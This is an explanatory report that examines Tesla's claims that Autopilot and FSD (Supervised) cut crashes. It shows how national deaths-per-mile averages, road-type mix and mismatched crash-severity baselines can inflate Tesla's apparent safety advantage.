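# Comparing the safety of Tesla's Autopilot with similar cars, and why national deaths-per-mile averages mislead

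## What Tesla has claimed and how crash rates are measured

Tesla sells software that steers, brakes and accelerates its cars while the driver watches the road. Since 2016 the company has argued that people who drive with this software crash less often than people who drive without it. It usually cites two figures, the miles Teslas travel per crash with the software on and the miles all vehicles in the United States travel per crash. Tesla's figure has always been higher, by a factor of between 1.4 and about 10. Tesla, journalists and safety researchers have argued for ten years about whether the software is the reason.

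### The systems and the driver's job

Autopilot, the older of Tesla's two systems, combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the car in front, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Tesla recommends Autopilot only for closed highways, according to the motoring journalist Nedelea (2025) in *Tesla Says Autopilot Is Getting Better. But It's Crashing More*. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD (Supervised), also handles turns at intersections, roundabouts, lane changes and highway exits, on any type of road including residential streets, according to Tesla's owner guide, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*.

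CBT News reported that Tesla has discontinued the Autopilot package in the United States and Canada, so a buyer of a new car who wants Autosteer must subscribe to FSD (Supervised) at $99 a month. Older figures for "Autopilot" and newer ones for "FSD" therefore cover different software on a different mix of roads.

Despite its name, FSD (Supervised) has the same level of automation as Autopilot. Both are Level 2, or partial automation, on the scale that engineers and regulators use, which runs from 0 (none) to 5 (full) and comes from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers. PAVE's public handout *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reproduces SAE's wording for Level 2: "You are driving whenever these driver support features are engaged". This applies even when the driver's feet are off the pedals and hands are off the wheel. The driver must supervise constantly, and steer, brake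 or accelerate whenever safety requires it. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), likewise defines Level 2 as help with both speed and steering for a driver who stays fully engaged at all times.

The level describes who is responsible, and has little to do with how capable the software is. Tesla makes this point in *Article 39*, a dashboard of safety evidence that supports its application for approval in Europe. SAE bases the level on the maker's design intention, so a car that can navigate a busy city is still Level 2 if its maker expects the driver to watch for hazards and step in. A cabin camera and a torque sensor check that the driver is paying attention. If the driver ignores a series of warnings, the car slows to a stop.

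A crash rate for Autopilot or FSD (Supervised) always measures the driver and the software together. If the software steers toward a barrier and the driver grabs the wheel in time, no crash is counted. Ten traffic-safety researchers raised this objection with Reuters, in an investigation that Carrier Management carried in May 2026. They said Tesla's executives describe a comparison between software and humans, but the figures compare human drivers with other human drivers who have help.

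Active safety features are a different kind of help. They work while a person drives; automatic emergency braking, for instance, brakes only when a collision is close. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) excludes hazard warnings from its levels of automation and allows for crash-avoidance features in cars at any level. A new car without partial automation therefore usually still has some electronic help, which matters when choosing cars to compare with a Tesla.

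### Rates, baselines and ratios

A crash rate is a number of events divided by an amount of exposure, the driving over which someone counted those events:

rate = events ÷ exposure

A crash rate is the number of events divided by exposure. The events may be deaths, injuries or crashes of a defined severity, and exposure is usually measured in miles, sometimes in years on the road. US government statistics give deaths per 100 million miles, a figure that had been slightly above 1 for some years when The Christian Science Monitor published *How safe is Tesla Autopilot?* in October 2016. Tesla prefers the inverse, miles per death or miles per crash. One death every 94 million miles equals 100 ÷ 94, or about 1.06, deaths per 100 million miles.

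The third common form comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. It counts driver deaths per million registered vehicle years, where a vehicle year is one vehicle registered for one year. The Christian Science Monitor converted one of these rates to miles. IIHS had found 28 driver deaths per million vehicle years for cars and light trucks of model year 2011. If each vehicle covers 12,000 miles a year, a million vehicle years is 12 billion miles, which gives roughly one driver death every 430 million miles. That is more than four times the distance in the national figure, mostly because IIHS counts only drivers of fairly new passenger vehicles, while the national total includes pedestrians, motorcyclists and everyone else who dies on the road.

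Miles per crash is easy to misread because a larger increase can mean a smaller drop in the crash rate. A rise from 5 million to 7 million miles per crash removes only about 0.06 crashes per million miles, while a rise from half a million to one million removes one crash per million miles, about 17 times as much.

Judging a rate requires a baseline, which is a second rate to compare it with. The choice of baseline can change the verdict. For example, a commuter's new route might be faster than the average journey in the city but slower than the old route at the same hour. The rate ratio is the first rate divided by the baseline. If a typist makes two mistakes a page and a colleague makes eight, the typist's rate ratio relative to the colleague is 0.25, or 75% fewer mistakes. Tesla's phrase "7x fewer" collisions means a rate ratio of one seventh, about 0.14, or 86% fewer collisions.

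A rate ratio can be calculated correctly and still mislead about causes. People carrying umbrellas get wet more often than people without them, because people carry umbrellas when it rains. This is called confounding, which occurs when a third factor is associated with the thing being studied and also affects the outcome. For Autopilot, the obvious third factor is highway driving, because drivers mostly use the system on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile with or without it.

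### The claims since 2016

Tesla made the comparison on 30 June 2016 in a statement headed "A Tragic Loss", whose full text appears in CleanTechnica's *1st Tesla Autopilot Fatality … After 130 Million Miles (Updates)* (2016). A Model S on Autopilot had struck a tractor trailer crossing a divided highway in Florida. Tesla wrote that neither the system nor the driver detected the trailer's white side against a bright sky, and neither braked. It called this the first known death in "just over 130 million miles where Autopilot was activated", and compared that with one death every 94 million miles among all US vehicles and one every 60 million worldwide.

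The rate ratio with the US figure is 94 ÷ 130, or 0.72. Autopilot users had driven 38% farther per death, which is a 28% lower death rate. Tesla called the data "unequivocal" and wrote that Autopilot, under a driver's oversight, brought "a statistically significant improvement in safety" over purely manual driving, but a single death cannot support that conclusion. By October the Christian Science Monitor had counted a second death, from an earlier crash in China that was not publicly known in June. With Elon Musk's updated total of 222 million Autopilot miles, the figure became one death per 111 million miles.

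Musk, Tesla's chief executive, went further in a July 2016 e-mail to a *Fortune* reporter, writing that universal Autopilot would have saved about half a million of the more than one million people who die on the world's roads each year. The worldwide figure in Tesla's statement would produce that answer, since 60 ÷ 130 is a little under one half. The calculation assumes that Autopilot would perform as well on every road as it had on the roads where Tesla owners chose to use it.

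Starting in the third quarter of 2018, Tesla published quarterly figures that counted crashes instead of deaths. Crashes are far more common, so the numbers were no longer tiny, but the comparison now depended on what Tesla and the government each counted as a crash. The first report gave one crash per 3.35 million miles on Autopilot and one per 481,000 miles nationally. Tesla's annual Impact Report used the more usual measure, crashes per million miles. According to The Driven's *Accident rate for Tesla 80% lower than US average with FSD* (2023), the report gave rates of 0.18 for Teslas on Autopilot, mostly on highways, 0.31 for Teslas using FSD off the highway, and 1.53 for the average US vehicle.

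Electrek (2025) pointed out that Tesla stopped publishing its quarterly figures for more than a year and, when it resumed in 2024, edited figures it had already released. In the current series, Autopilot's best quarter was the first of 2024, at 7.63 million miles per crash. By the third quarter of 2025 the figure had fallen to 6.36 million, but Tesla could still claim a ninefold advantage over the national figure of 702,000.

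The claim of "10 times safer" grew out of these reports. Tesla's *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* (2024), which the company first posted on X in December 2023 as a reply to a *Washington Post* article, described Autopilot as "~10X safer than US average". Reuters traced the claim only as far back as July 2025, when Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, applied it to FSD, telling investors that "a car on FSD being 10x safer" would drive sales. Tesla's figure for the second quarter of 2025, 6.69 million miles per crash against a US average of 702,000, was for driving with "Autopilot technology", but Teslarati's *Tesla Q2 2025 vehicle safety report* (2025) also presented it as proof that FSD makes driving almost ten times safer. According to Reuters, the figures behind the claim mixed the two systems, and the Autopilot miles, which drivers cover mainly on highways, raised the result.

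In November 2025 Tesla published a new safety page covering FSD (Supervised) alone. It reported 715 major collisions, or one every 5,109,476 miles, against a US average of one every 698,781, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025). Tesla's claimed safety advantage fell to seven times for both major and minor collisions, and to five times for collisions off the highway. Phil Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, judged in *New Tesla FSD safety data* (2025) that none of the three claims held up against the fine print. At that month's shareholder meeting, board chair Robyn Denholm repeated the tenfold claim, while Musk showed a chart with "85% less crashes", or slightly under seven times fewer.

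The multiple has since risen again. According to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026), Tesla reported in February 2026 that there had been 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles with FSD on, compared with one per 660,000 miles nationally. Teslarati (2026) gave the exact FSD rate, one per 5,300,676 miles. The table lists these pairs of figures with rate ratios calculated from Tesla's own numbers.

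| Period or date | System and event | Miles per event, Tesla | Miles per event, US | Rate ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | Autopilot, deaths | 130 million | 94 million | 0.72 | CleanTechnica |
| Q3 2018 | Autopilot, crashes | 3.35 million | 481,000 | 0.14 | Nedelea |
| Q4 2022 | Autopilot, crashes | 4.85 million | 652,000 | 0.13 | Tesla |
| Q3 2025 | Autopilot, crashes | 6.36 million | 702,000 | 0.11 | Nedelea |
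| November 2025 | FSD, major collisions | 5.11 million | 699,000 | 0.14 | Tesla North |
| February 2026 | FSD, major collisions | 5.30 million | 660,000 | 0.12 | Drive Tesla Canada |

Tesla's claimed advantage depends on the US national figure as well as its own. Between November 2025 and February 2026 the advantage grew from 7.3 to 8.0 times, and more than half of that growth came from a drop in the national figure rather than better results with FSD. Between 2018 and 2025 the national figure rose by almost half.

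By July 2026 Tesla was reporting 5.5 million miles per major collision, according to *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Tesla's newest headline claim is nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (24 November 2026), from Motorhead, a newsletter critical of Tesla.

Tesla's European figures are lower and use a different baseline, manually driven Teslas. In July 2026, Tesla said FSD (Supervised) was 5.2 times safer than manual driving over 65 million kilometres in five EU countries. EVwire reported in September that the figure had fallen to 4.1 after 102 million kilometres.

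### Why Tesla publishes a national average

Tesla bases its safety case on comparisons with its own manually driven cars as well as with the national average. In its notes on method, it calls the first comparison "the most direct and statistically valid" because the same sensors and reporting system collect the data for both groups. It reasonably includes a national figure because Teslas share the road with other vehicles, which makes the general safety of US roads a natural benchmark, and government data are the best source for that.

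Tesla calculates the figure by dividing the miles that all US vehicles travel by the number of vehicles in crashes from a federal sample, in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed away. It considered two other federal sources. One includes many minor crashes, about 72% of them with property damage only, and the other covers only deaths. Tesla judged the tow-away sample closest to its own "major collisions", although Reuters found that Tesla counts crashes that set off airbags, a stricter test. Tesla also points out that many crashes are never reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that this is true of 60% of crashes with property damage only and 32% of those with injuries. To the extent that such crashes are missing from the baseline, the comparison makes Tesla look worse than it should.

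The averages for minor collisions and for particular types of road are less well supported. Federal sources don't separate highway from non-highway crashes in a way that matches Tesla's data, so Tesla applies the split from its own manually driven cars to the whole country. It does the same with the ratio of minor to major collisions. Tesla justifies this by pointing to the size of its fleet, more than three million cars across every state. But the claim of "5x fewer off-highway collisions" holds only if the average American's crashes are divided between road types in the same proportions as a Tesla owner's.

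Tesla's *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* calls it "morally indefensible" to keep these systems from a wider set of consumers when the data show that they save lives. If the systems do prevent crashes, delaying them means that some people are hurt in crashes that could have been avoided, and critics who ask for better evidence should admit this. But the argument holds only if the software causes the difference in crash rates, and Tesla's statements on that vary. For the American public, it calls the improvement "clear and undeniable". In its European dashboard, it concedes that its fleet data do not control for traffic, weather or time of day, and asks readers to treat the results as "observational associations", not causal estimates.

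In a letter of 16 June 2026 to NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, Senator Markey's office (2026) wrote of "serious statistical problems" in Tesla's claims. A buyer is choosing between a new Tesla and another new car at about the same price, and later, on each trip, whether to use its driver-assistance system. A regulator has to decide whether fewer people would be hurt if the same drivers made the same journeys with the system than without it. These decisions need different baselines, and the average American vehicle is of little use for any of them. A claim that a Tesla is "safer" therefore needs to specify what it is being compared with.

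## What a national deaths-per-mile average contains

In 2024, 39,254 people died on US roads while Americans drove 3,294 billion miles, according to NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026). That is 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, or one death every 84 million miles. The rate has since fallen to 1.10 for 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026), and to 1.02 for the first half of 2026, according to its press release *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (10 November 2026). The most recent full breakdown is for 2024, so most of the figures below come from that year.

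NHTSA counts any death within 30 days of a crash that involves a motor vehicle on a road open to the public, regardless of who died or who caused the crash. The National Safety Council, a nonprofit, also counts deaths up to a year after the crash and deaths from crashes away from public roads. Its *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives a rate of 1.12 for the same six months, about 10% above NHTSA's.

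### Who dies

The table groups the 2024 deaths by where the victim was. The last column divides each group's deaths by the total miles driven by all vehicles, so it shows how much the group adds to the national rate. It does not show the risk per mile of riding a motorcycle, which would require dividing motorcycle deaths by motorcycle miles alone.

| Victims | Deaths in 2024 | Share of all deaths | Contribution to the national rate |
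|---|---|---|---|
| Occupants of cars | 10,675 | 27% | 0.32 |
| Occupants of SUVs, pickups and vans | 12,038 | 31% | 0.37 |
| Occupants of large trucks | 920 | 2% | 0.03 |
| Occupants of buses and other vehicles | 840 | 2% | 0.03 |
| Motorcyclists | 6,228 | 16% | 0.19 |
| Pedestrians | 7,080 | 18% | 0.21 |
| Cyclists | 1,103 | 3% | 0.03 |
| Others outside vehicles | 370 | 1% | 0.01 |
| Total | 39,254 | 100% | 1.19 |

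Only 58% of the people killed were in the kind of vehicle that Tesla sells or competes with, and they account for 0.69 of the 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles. Another 38% were motorcyclists or people outside vehicles, up from a low of 20% in 1996.

Large trucks are involved in more deaths than their row in the table shows. Crashes involving one killed 5,340 people, about 14% of the total. Of them, 3,753 were in another vehicle, and the table lists most of those as occupants of cars, SUVs, pickups or vans.

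### Where and how they die

Urban roads had 22,905 of the deaths and rural roads had 16,006, but Americans drive far fewer miles on rural roads. According to an NHTSA figure that Koopman cites, the death rate per mile is 1.92 times higher in rural areas. Pedestrians, cyclists and others outside vehicles were 31% of the dead on urban roads and 9% on rural roads.

Death rates differ even more between states. For the first quarter of 2026, NHTSA estimated 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles in Minnesota and 1.60 in Mississippi. A carmaker that sold only in Minnesota could claim a death rate about half the national average even if its cars were no safer than others.

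In 2024, 11,904 people, or 30% of those killed on US roads, died in crashes where at least one driver or motorcycle rider had a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08 grams per decilitre or more. (NHTSA estimates the concentration when there is no test result.) These deaths contribute 0.36 per 100 million miles to the national rate. Speeding was a factor in crashes that led to 29% of deaths, many of which are also in the alcohol count.

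Seat belts make an even larger difference. About 91% of adults in front seats wear one, but among passenger vehicle occupants who died and whose belt use is known, 48% were not wearing one. Taken at face value, these figures imply that an unbelted person is nearly ten times as likely to die as a belted one. This estimate is rough because the belt-use survey covers only front seats, and people who skip the belt may also drive more dangerously. Whatever the cause, drivers who nearly always buckle up will have a much lower death rate than the national average, whether or not their cars have software like Autopilot.

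Of the 41,912 passenger-vehicle drivers involved in fatal crashes in 2024, including those who survived, 43% were drunk, speeding or unbelted.

*Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2021) argues that an automated vehicle with an average crash rate is "somewhere between drunk and sober". To find a better benchmark, Goodall used a study of more than 3,500 drivers over some 30 million miles. Analysts coded the crashes, and a sample of ordinary driving, for risk factors such as alcohol, fatigue and distraction. "Model" driving, which is sober, rested, attentive and cautious, made up 18.7% of the ordinary driving but only 12.3% of the crashes. The average driver therefore crashes about 1.5 times as often per mile as a model driver (0.187 ÷ 0.123), with 20.2 crashes per million miles compared with 13.5. These rates are high because the study counted low-speed bumps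 that did no damage.

In Goodall's data, leaving out drunk driving alone lowers the crash rate only from 20.2 to 20.1, while leaving out distraction lowers it to 13.5. Yet nearly a third of deaths occur in crashes with a drunk driver. An average of all crashes therefore reflects a very different mix of causes than an average of deaths, and a benchmark that suits one may not suit the other.

### The first Autopilot comparison

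In its 2016 statement, Tesla compared one death in 130 million Autopilot miles with one in 94 million miles nationally. The national figure included everyone in the table above, while Tesla's included only known deaths that occurred while Autopilot was in use. Drivers mostly used Autopilot on divided highways, where there are few pedestrians or cyclists.

Fortune's *Regulators examine a fatal crash with Tesla's Autopilot* (2016) quoted Tesla's phrase "first known fatality". The word "known" matters because NHTSA tries to record every road death in the country, while Tesla could count only the deaths it had learned of and linked to Autopilot. Tesla had missed the earlier crash in China, which came to light later.

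The most detailed press critique that year, in the Christian Science Monitor, pointed out that only 36% of the people who died on US roads in 2015 were in passenger cars, with another 28% in light trucks. It said Tesla was in effect equating the Florida crash with "a pedestrian being run over by a bus". IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024* lists 35,485 deaths and 3,095 billion miles for 2015. If 64% of the victims were in cars and light trucks, there was roughly one such death every 136 million miles. That is slightly better than Autopilot's 130 million, so Tesla's claimed advantage disappears. The 136 million is somewhat too high because it includes miles driven by heavy trucks and motorcycles.

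The national death rate was rising at the time, and by NHTSA's final count it reached 1.19 per 100 million miles in 2016, or one death every 84 million miles. Autopilot's one death in 130 million miles would have compared better with that rate than Tesla claimed.

To show how little a single death can prove, the Monitor imagined that the Tesla in Florida had carried three passengers who also died. With the death in China and Tesla's updated mileage, Autopilot's record would then have been one death every 44 million miles, more than twice as bad as the national average. The newspaper called this exercise nonsense. It also replaced the mixed national figure with the IIHS rate for drivers of fairly new vehicles, which made Autopilot look more than three times as dangerous as a typical passenger vehicle, but it called the Autopilot figure in that comparison almost meaningless. The same crash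 could make Autopilot look safer or much more dangerous, depending on the baseline and on how many people were in the car.

The Monitor also argued that the comparison would be unfair even with plenty of data. Drivers used Autopilot mostly in daylight, in good weather and on dry roads. Tesla owners tended to be wealthy and middle-aged, with few teenagers or drunk drivers, and the car was heavy, with a low centre of gravity. The newspaper gave no measurements for these differences, but all of them would make Autopilot look better. It suggested that the only valid benchmark might be Teslas driven without Autopilot for a few billion miles on four-lane roads in good weather. In comments the Monitor quoted from *MIT Technology Review*, Alain Kornhauser, who teaches transportation at Princeton, said the comparison "has no meaning", and Bryant Walker Smith of the University of South Carolina called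 it "ludicrous on the face of it".

### How the mix of driving determines the rate

A death rate for a whole country is a weighted average. If every mile falls under one of several conditions, such as types of road, then

overall rate = sum over all conditions of (share of miles in that condition × death rate in that condition)

Two groups can have different overall death rates because their risks differ in the same conditions, or because they drive different shares of their miles in each condition. Only the first difference could show that a system makes driving safer.

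Here is a toy example with invented numbers. Suppose that highways have 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles and all other roads have 1.6. The country's vehicles drive 30% of their miles on highways. Their overall rate is

(0.3 × 0.5) + (0.7 × 1.6) = 0.15 + 1.12 = 1.27

Now suppose that drivers use a driver-assistance system that has no effect on safety at all. On each type of road, the risk with the system is exactly the same as without it. But drivers like to use it on highways, which make up 90% of its miles. Its overall rate is

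(0.9 × 0.5) + (0.1 × 1.6) = 0.45 + 0.16 = 0.61

The system looks about twice as safe as the average, although it has prevented no deaths. If it were 10% more dangerous than ordinary driving on every road, the rates would be 0.55 on highways and 1.76 elsewhere, and the overall rate would rise only to 0.67.

| Toy example | Highway share of miles | Highway rate | Rate on other roads | Overall rate | How many times as safe it looks |
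|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All vehicles | 30% | 0.50 | 1.60 | 1.27 | 1.0 |
| System with no effect | 90% | 0.50 | 1.60 | 0.61 | 2.1 |
| System that is 10% worse | 90% | 0.55 | 1.76 | 0.67 | 1.9 |

A system with more deaths per mile than ordinary driving on every type of road still looks 1.9 times as safe when compared with the national average. It would look worse than the average only if it were more than twice as dangerous as ordinary driving on each type of road.

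In the toy example, one road type has 3.2 times the death rate of the other. Real gaps can be larger. Koopman cites Pennsylvania data in which state highways without controlled access had 6.5 times the death rate per mile of the state's turnpike.

The same formula works for sober and drunk drivers, or for old and new vehicles. Vehicle age matters because Teslas are on average much younger than the US fleet. The formula is often hard to apply because it requires the miles driven in each condition as well as the deaths, and crash records contain only the crashes. Goodall points out that nobody can work out the risk of distracted driving without knowing how many miles people drive while distracted and do not crash. Road type is easier to account for because mileage estimates exist for it, and some researchers have adjusted for the roads on which drivers use Autopilot.

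### Why more miles do not help

Tesla often cites the distance its customers have driven with FSD, which passed 8 billion miles in February 2026 according to Tesla North's *Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026). A larger total does reduce one problem, the effect of chance on the death rate. With only one or two deaths, as in 2016, chance could produce almost any rate.

But more miles do not change the mix of road types. In the toy example, the system with no effect would have about 61 deaths in 10 billion miles, and the margin of error on its rate would be roughly 25% either way. After 100 billion miles there would be about 610 deaths, and the margin would shrink to 8%. The estimate would stay near 0.61 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with the national rate of 1.27. An analyst who ignored road types would become more certain of the false conclusion that the system halves the risk of death.

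Collecting more data would not make the harmful system easier to detect. Its rate would settle at 0.67, and with enough data its apparent advantage over the average would pass any test of statistical significance. Such a test can rule out chance as the reason for a difference, but it cannot show whether the roads or the software produced it. The analyst would have to compare highway miles with highway miles to find the harm, which would take far fewer miles than trying to fix the problem by adding more of the same data.

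### The projection of 32,000 lives saved

Tesla has also used its comparison with the average to estimate that universal use of FSD could save more than 32,000 lives and prevent 1.9 million injuries a year in the United States. In 2016, Musk used similar reasoning to claim that Autopilot could save half a million lives worldwide.

According to the Reuters investigation in Carrier Management, the projection assumes that FSD-equipped Teslas would replace every US vehicle, including freight trucks and motorcycles, and that each would be at least seven times safer than the vehicle it replaced. Some of the researchers Reuters consulted called the resulting figures meaningless. *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (Stan, 2026) describes a claim based on such an assumption as "less a measurement than a hypothetical".

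The make-up of the national total shows how much depends on that assumption. Saving 32,000 people would have meant preventing 82% of all road deaths in 2024. Only 22,713 people died in cars, SUVs, pickups and vans, so even if all of them had survived, Tesla would have needed to save more than 9,000 others. Some of those are plausible, since a car that brakes for a pedestrian saves someone outside it, and a car that yields to a motorcycle may save its rider. But if motorcycles and large trucks stayed on the road, and their riders and occupants died in the same numbers as now, they would account for 7,148 deaths. The projection would then hold only if no more than about 100 other people died on the road in the whole country.

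Tesla says FSD would save lives by eliminating common human errors such as distraction, speeding and impairment. In 2024, NHTSA counted 11,904 deaths in crashes with a drunk driver, 11,288 in crashes that involved speeding and 3,208 in crashes that involved distraction. These add up to 26,400, which is too high because many crashes belong to more than one group. Police also miss a lot of distraction and drug impairment, so the true number is uncertain. But even if FSD prevented every death in the official counts, the total would fall well short of 32,000. It is also unclear whether FSD would eliminate speeding. Former Tesla employees told Reuters that they regularly saw the system exceed speed limits in the videos they reviewed.

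More fundamentally, Tesla measured FSD's advantage on the miles its customers chose to drive with it, which are mostly highway miles, and then applied that advantage to all miles. Someone who did this with the harmful system in the toy example would compare 0.67 with 1.27 and predict that universal use would cut deaths by 47%, saving almost 19,000 lives a year in a country with 40,000 annual road deaths. But the system is 10% worse than ordinary driving on every road, so universal use would cause 4,000 more deaths a year. Tesla also calculated its ratio from crashes but used it to project deaths, although it does not publish a death rate for FSD.

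The projection is more defensible as a rough ceiling. Tesla says what FSD "could" do if everyone used it, and its estimate gives some idea of how many deaths a much safer vehicle might prevent if it replaced every vehicle on the road. Regulators need to consider effects on that scale, because a technology that prevented even a tenth of US road deaths would save almost 4,000 people a year. But the estimate isn't evidence that FSD would prevent that many deaths, because FSD's safety is one of its assumptions.

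### What the average is good for

NHTSA uses the national rate to track road deaths relative to how much the country drives, and the rate works well for this. It fell from 3.35 in 1975 to 1.19 in 2024. It rose sharply in the pandemic, then fell from 1.38 in 2021 to 1.10 in 2025. By the first quarter of 2026, deaths had fallen year over year for 16 quarters in a row. Including everyone is an advantage here, since the goal is to reduce deaths of every kind. The exact definition of a road death also matters less, as long as it stays the same. The National Safety Council's rate for the first half of 2026 was well above NHTSA's, but both fell by about 3% from the year before.

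Breaking deaths down by category can help show where a change came from. NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026) estimated that in 2025 deaths fell by 13% among unbelted occupants of passenger vehicles and by 8% among both motorcyclists and pedestrians, but rose by 4% among cyclists.

Year-to-year changes in the national average make it harder to use as a benchmark for a car's safety. In 2020 Americans drove 11% fewer miles than in 2019, but 7% more people died in crashes, so the rate rose from 1.11 to 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles. A carmaker whose own death rate had stayed the same could have claimed that its advantage over the average had grown by a fifth.

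The average can still reasonably serve as a rough public yardstick. It is easy to understand, and a government agency compiles it from a count of every known road death, so a carmaker cannot pick the baseline that suits it best. It also describes the risk people currently live with, including drunk drivers and old cars, and a new technology ought to do at least as well. Tesla uses the US average as supporting evidence, writing that it "simply reinforces" what the company finds when it compares FSD with manually driven Teslas.

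The mix of roads is unlikely to explain the whole gap between Tesla's figures and the national average. In the toy example, even a system that drivers used only on highways would look just 2.5 times as safe as the average, while Tesla claims a factor of seven to nine. But Tesla's figures differ from the national ones in several ways at once, and the effects can multiply. If easier roads, newer cars and more careful drivers each halved the crash rate independently, a Tesla would look eight times as safe with no help from the software. Finding out whether each effect is really that large requires data beyond the national average.

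The average is more useful for detecting a very dangerous system. If a system used mostly on highways had a higher death rate than the whole country, including its motorcycles, drunk drivers and rural roads, a regulator with enough data to rule out chance would have good reason to investigate at once. In the toy example, such a system would have to be more than twice as dangerous as ordinary driving. A rate below the average is much weaker evidence of safety, because an ordinary car driven mostly on highways would have one too.

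## Which crashes are counted

A crash rate depends on what counts as a crash. Some datasets include a scrape in a car park, while others include only fatal crashes. When Tesla compares its cars with the national average, it uses a stricter definition of a crash for its own cars than for other cars, which accounts for a large part of the claimed advantage.

### The severity ladder

The table lists six levels at which researchers, regulators and carmakers count crashes, from most to least common. The first distance comes from the study of recorded driving that Goodall used for the 2021 benchmarks, and the airbag figure comes from a calculation described below.

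| Level of severity | Who counts at this level | US average miles per event |
|---|---|---|
| Any contact, even without damage | Researchers who record ordinary driving | about 50,000 |
| Police report | NHTSA's general crash sample | – |
| Tow truck removes a vehicle | NHTSA's tow-away sample, Tesla's "US average" | about 700,000 |
| Airbag deploys | Tesla's "major collisions" | about 2.2 million |
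| Injury | NHTSA's crash-reporting order, if someone goes to hospital | – |
| Death | NHTSA's count of road deaths | 84 million |

A car can kill a pedestrian without its airbags deploying, so Tesla's count of major collisions could miss such a death. Tesla acknowledges in its methodology notes that federal records of fatal crashes include some in which no airbag deployed.

Tesla defines a major collision as one that sets off airbags "or other non-reversible pyrotechnic restraints", according to *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*. These other restraints include seat-belt tensioners. In the dashboard for European regulators, Tesla describes its less severe collisions as events in which the restraint system came close to firing, so even a "minor" collision is more serious than most parking bumps.

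A comparison of crash rates is misleading if it counts major collisions for one car and minor collisions for another. In Tesla's data for January to October 2025, people manually driving Teslas with active safety features in North America covered about 25 billion miles and had 12,668 major collisions and about 38,600 minor ones. That is one major collision every 2 million miles and one minor collision every 650,000 miles. If two cars both had this record, comparing the major collision rate of one with the minor collision rate of the other would make the first look three times as safe.

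### Tow trucks and airbags

Tesla compares its own crashes in which an airbag or another restraint fired with a US average based on crashes in which a vehicle was towed. A car with a broken wheel may need a tow even though the impact was too mild to fire an airbag.

Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan transportation researcher and former NHTSA statistician, redid the calculation for the Reuters investigation that Carrier Management carried in May 2026. The federal data include crashes with airbag deployments, so Benedetti could count airbag crashes for both Teslas and the average vehicle. On that basis, Teslas using FSD or Autopilot travelled about three times as far between crashes as the average vehicle, compared with ten times as far by Tesla's method. Two other traffic-safety researchers checked the calculation and agreed with it.

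The original claim is the product of two numbers:

10 ≈ 3 × 3.3

The first is the like-for-like advantage. The second is how much farther the average US vehicle travels per airbag crash than per tow-away crash, which doesn't depend on Teslas. Tesla's method would inflate any carmaker's result by the same factor, so a car exactly as safe as the average would look 3.3 times as safe.

Benedetti corrected one error in the comparison but said that even the threefold figure does not mean FSD is three times safer than the average driver. The comparison is still between fairly new cars and a much older national fleet, and drivers still choose when to turn the system on.

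The corrected figure may be slightly unfair to Tesla. If Tesla counts crashes that triggered only a seat-belt tensioner, and the federal count includes only crashes in which an airbag deployed, Tesla's definition is broader. But the original method favours Tesla by counting every vehicle involved in a tow-away crash, so the national rate includes cars that were driven away from crashes in which another car was towed.

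Tesla changed its figures in November 2025 to cover only FSD, but it kept the tow-away baseline. Since the mismatch is in the national figure, roughly the same correction should apply to the newer claims. Dividing by 3.3 changes "seven times fewer" major collisions to about two times fewer, and the latest "nine times fewer" to a little under three times fewer.

Tesla says it chose the tow-away sample because it is the closest match in severity and does not depend on whether anyone was hurt. Those are sensible reasons for choosing it over the other federal samples, but they do not explain why Tesla used every crash in it. Tesla also says it kept filtering "strictly minimal" to protect the integrity of the method, but selecting only the airbag crashes would have taken one filter and removed a threefold error. Koopman pointed out in 2025 that Tesla mentions the mismatch on its page but does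 not appear to correct for it. Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions.

The error carries over to minor collisions, because Tesla scales its national rate of minor collisions from its national rate of major ones. If the rate of major collisions is three times too high, so is the rate of minor ones. Tesla's report gives 2.9 million miles per major collision with FSD against 505,000 nationally, and 986,000 miles per minor collision against 178,000. (The 505,000 matches the off-highway baseline that Koopman quotes.) By these figures, cars using FSD travel 5.7 times as far per major collision and 5.5 times as far per minor one. Both ratios depend on the same tow-away figure, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

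### The seconds before a crash

Drivers often take over when they see trouble coming, so anyone counting crashes has to decide how long after a takeover the system still bears some responsibility. Tesla counts a crash against FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact. In a passage that Koopman quotes, Tesla says this allows for the time drivers need "to recognize potential hazards and take manual control of the vehicle". The rule is better than counting only crashes with FSD on at impact, because it still includes a crash when the driver takes over a second before it.

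Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required manufacturers to report certain crashes if driving automation was engaged within 30 seconds of the crash. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that this window allows for the handoff between car and driver and for confusion about which of them is in control. It adds that changing the window now could make it hard to compare new reports with old ones. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) also treats a system as "engaged" if the driver tried unsuccessfully to turn it on during those 30 seconds.

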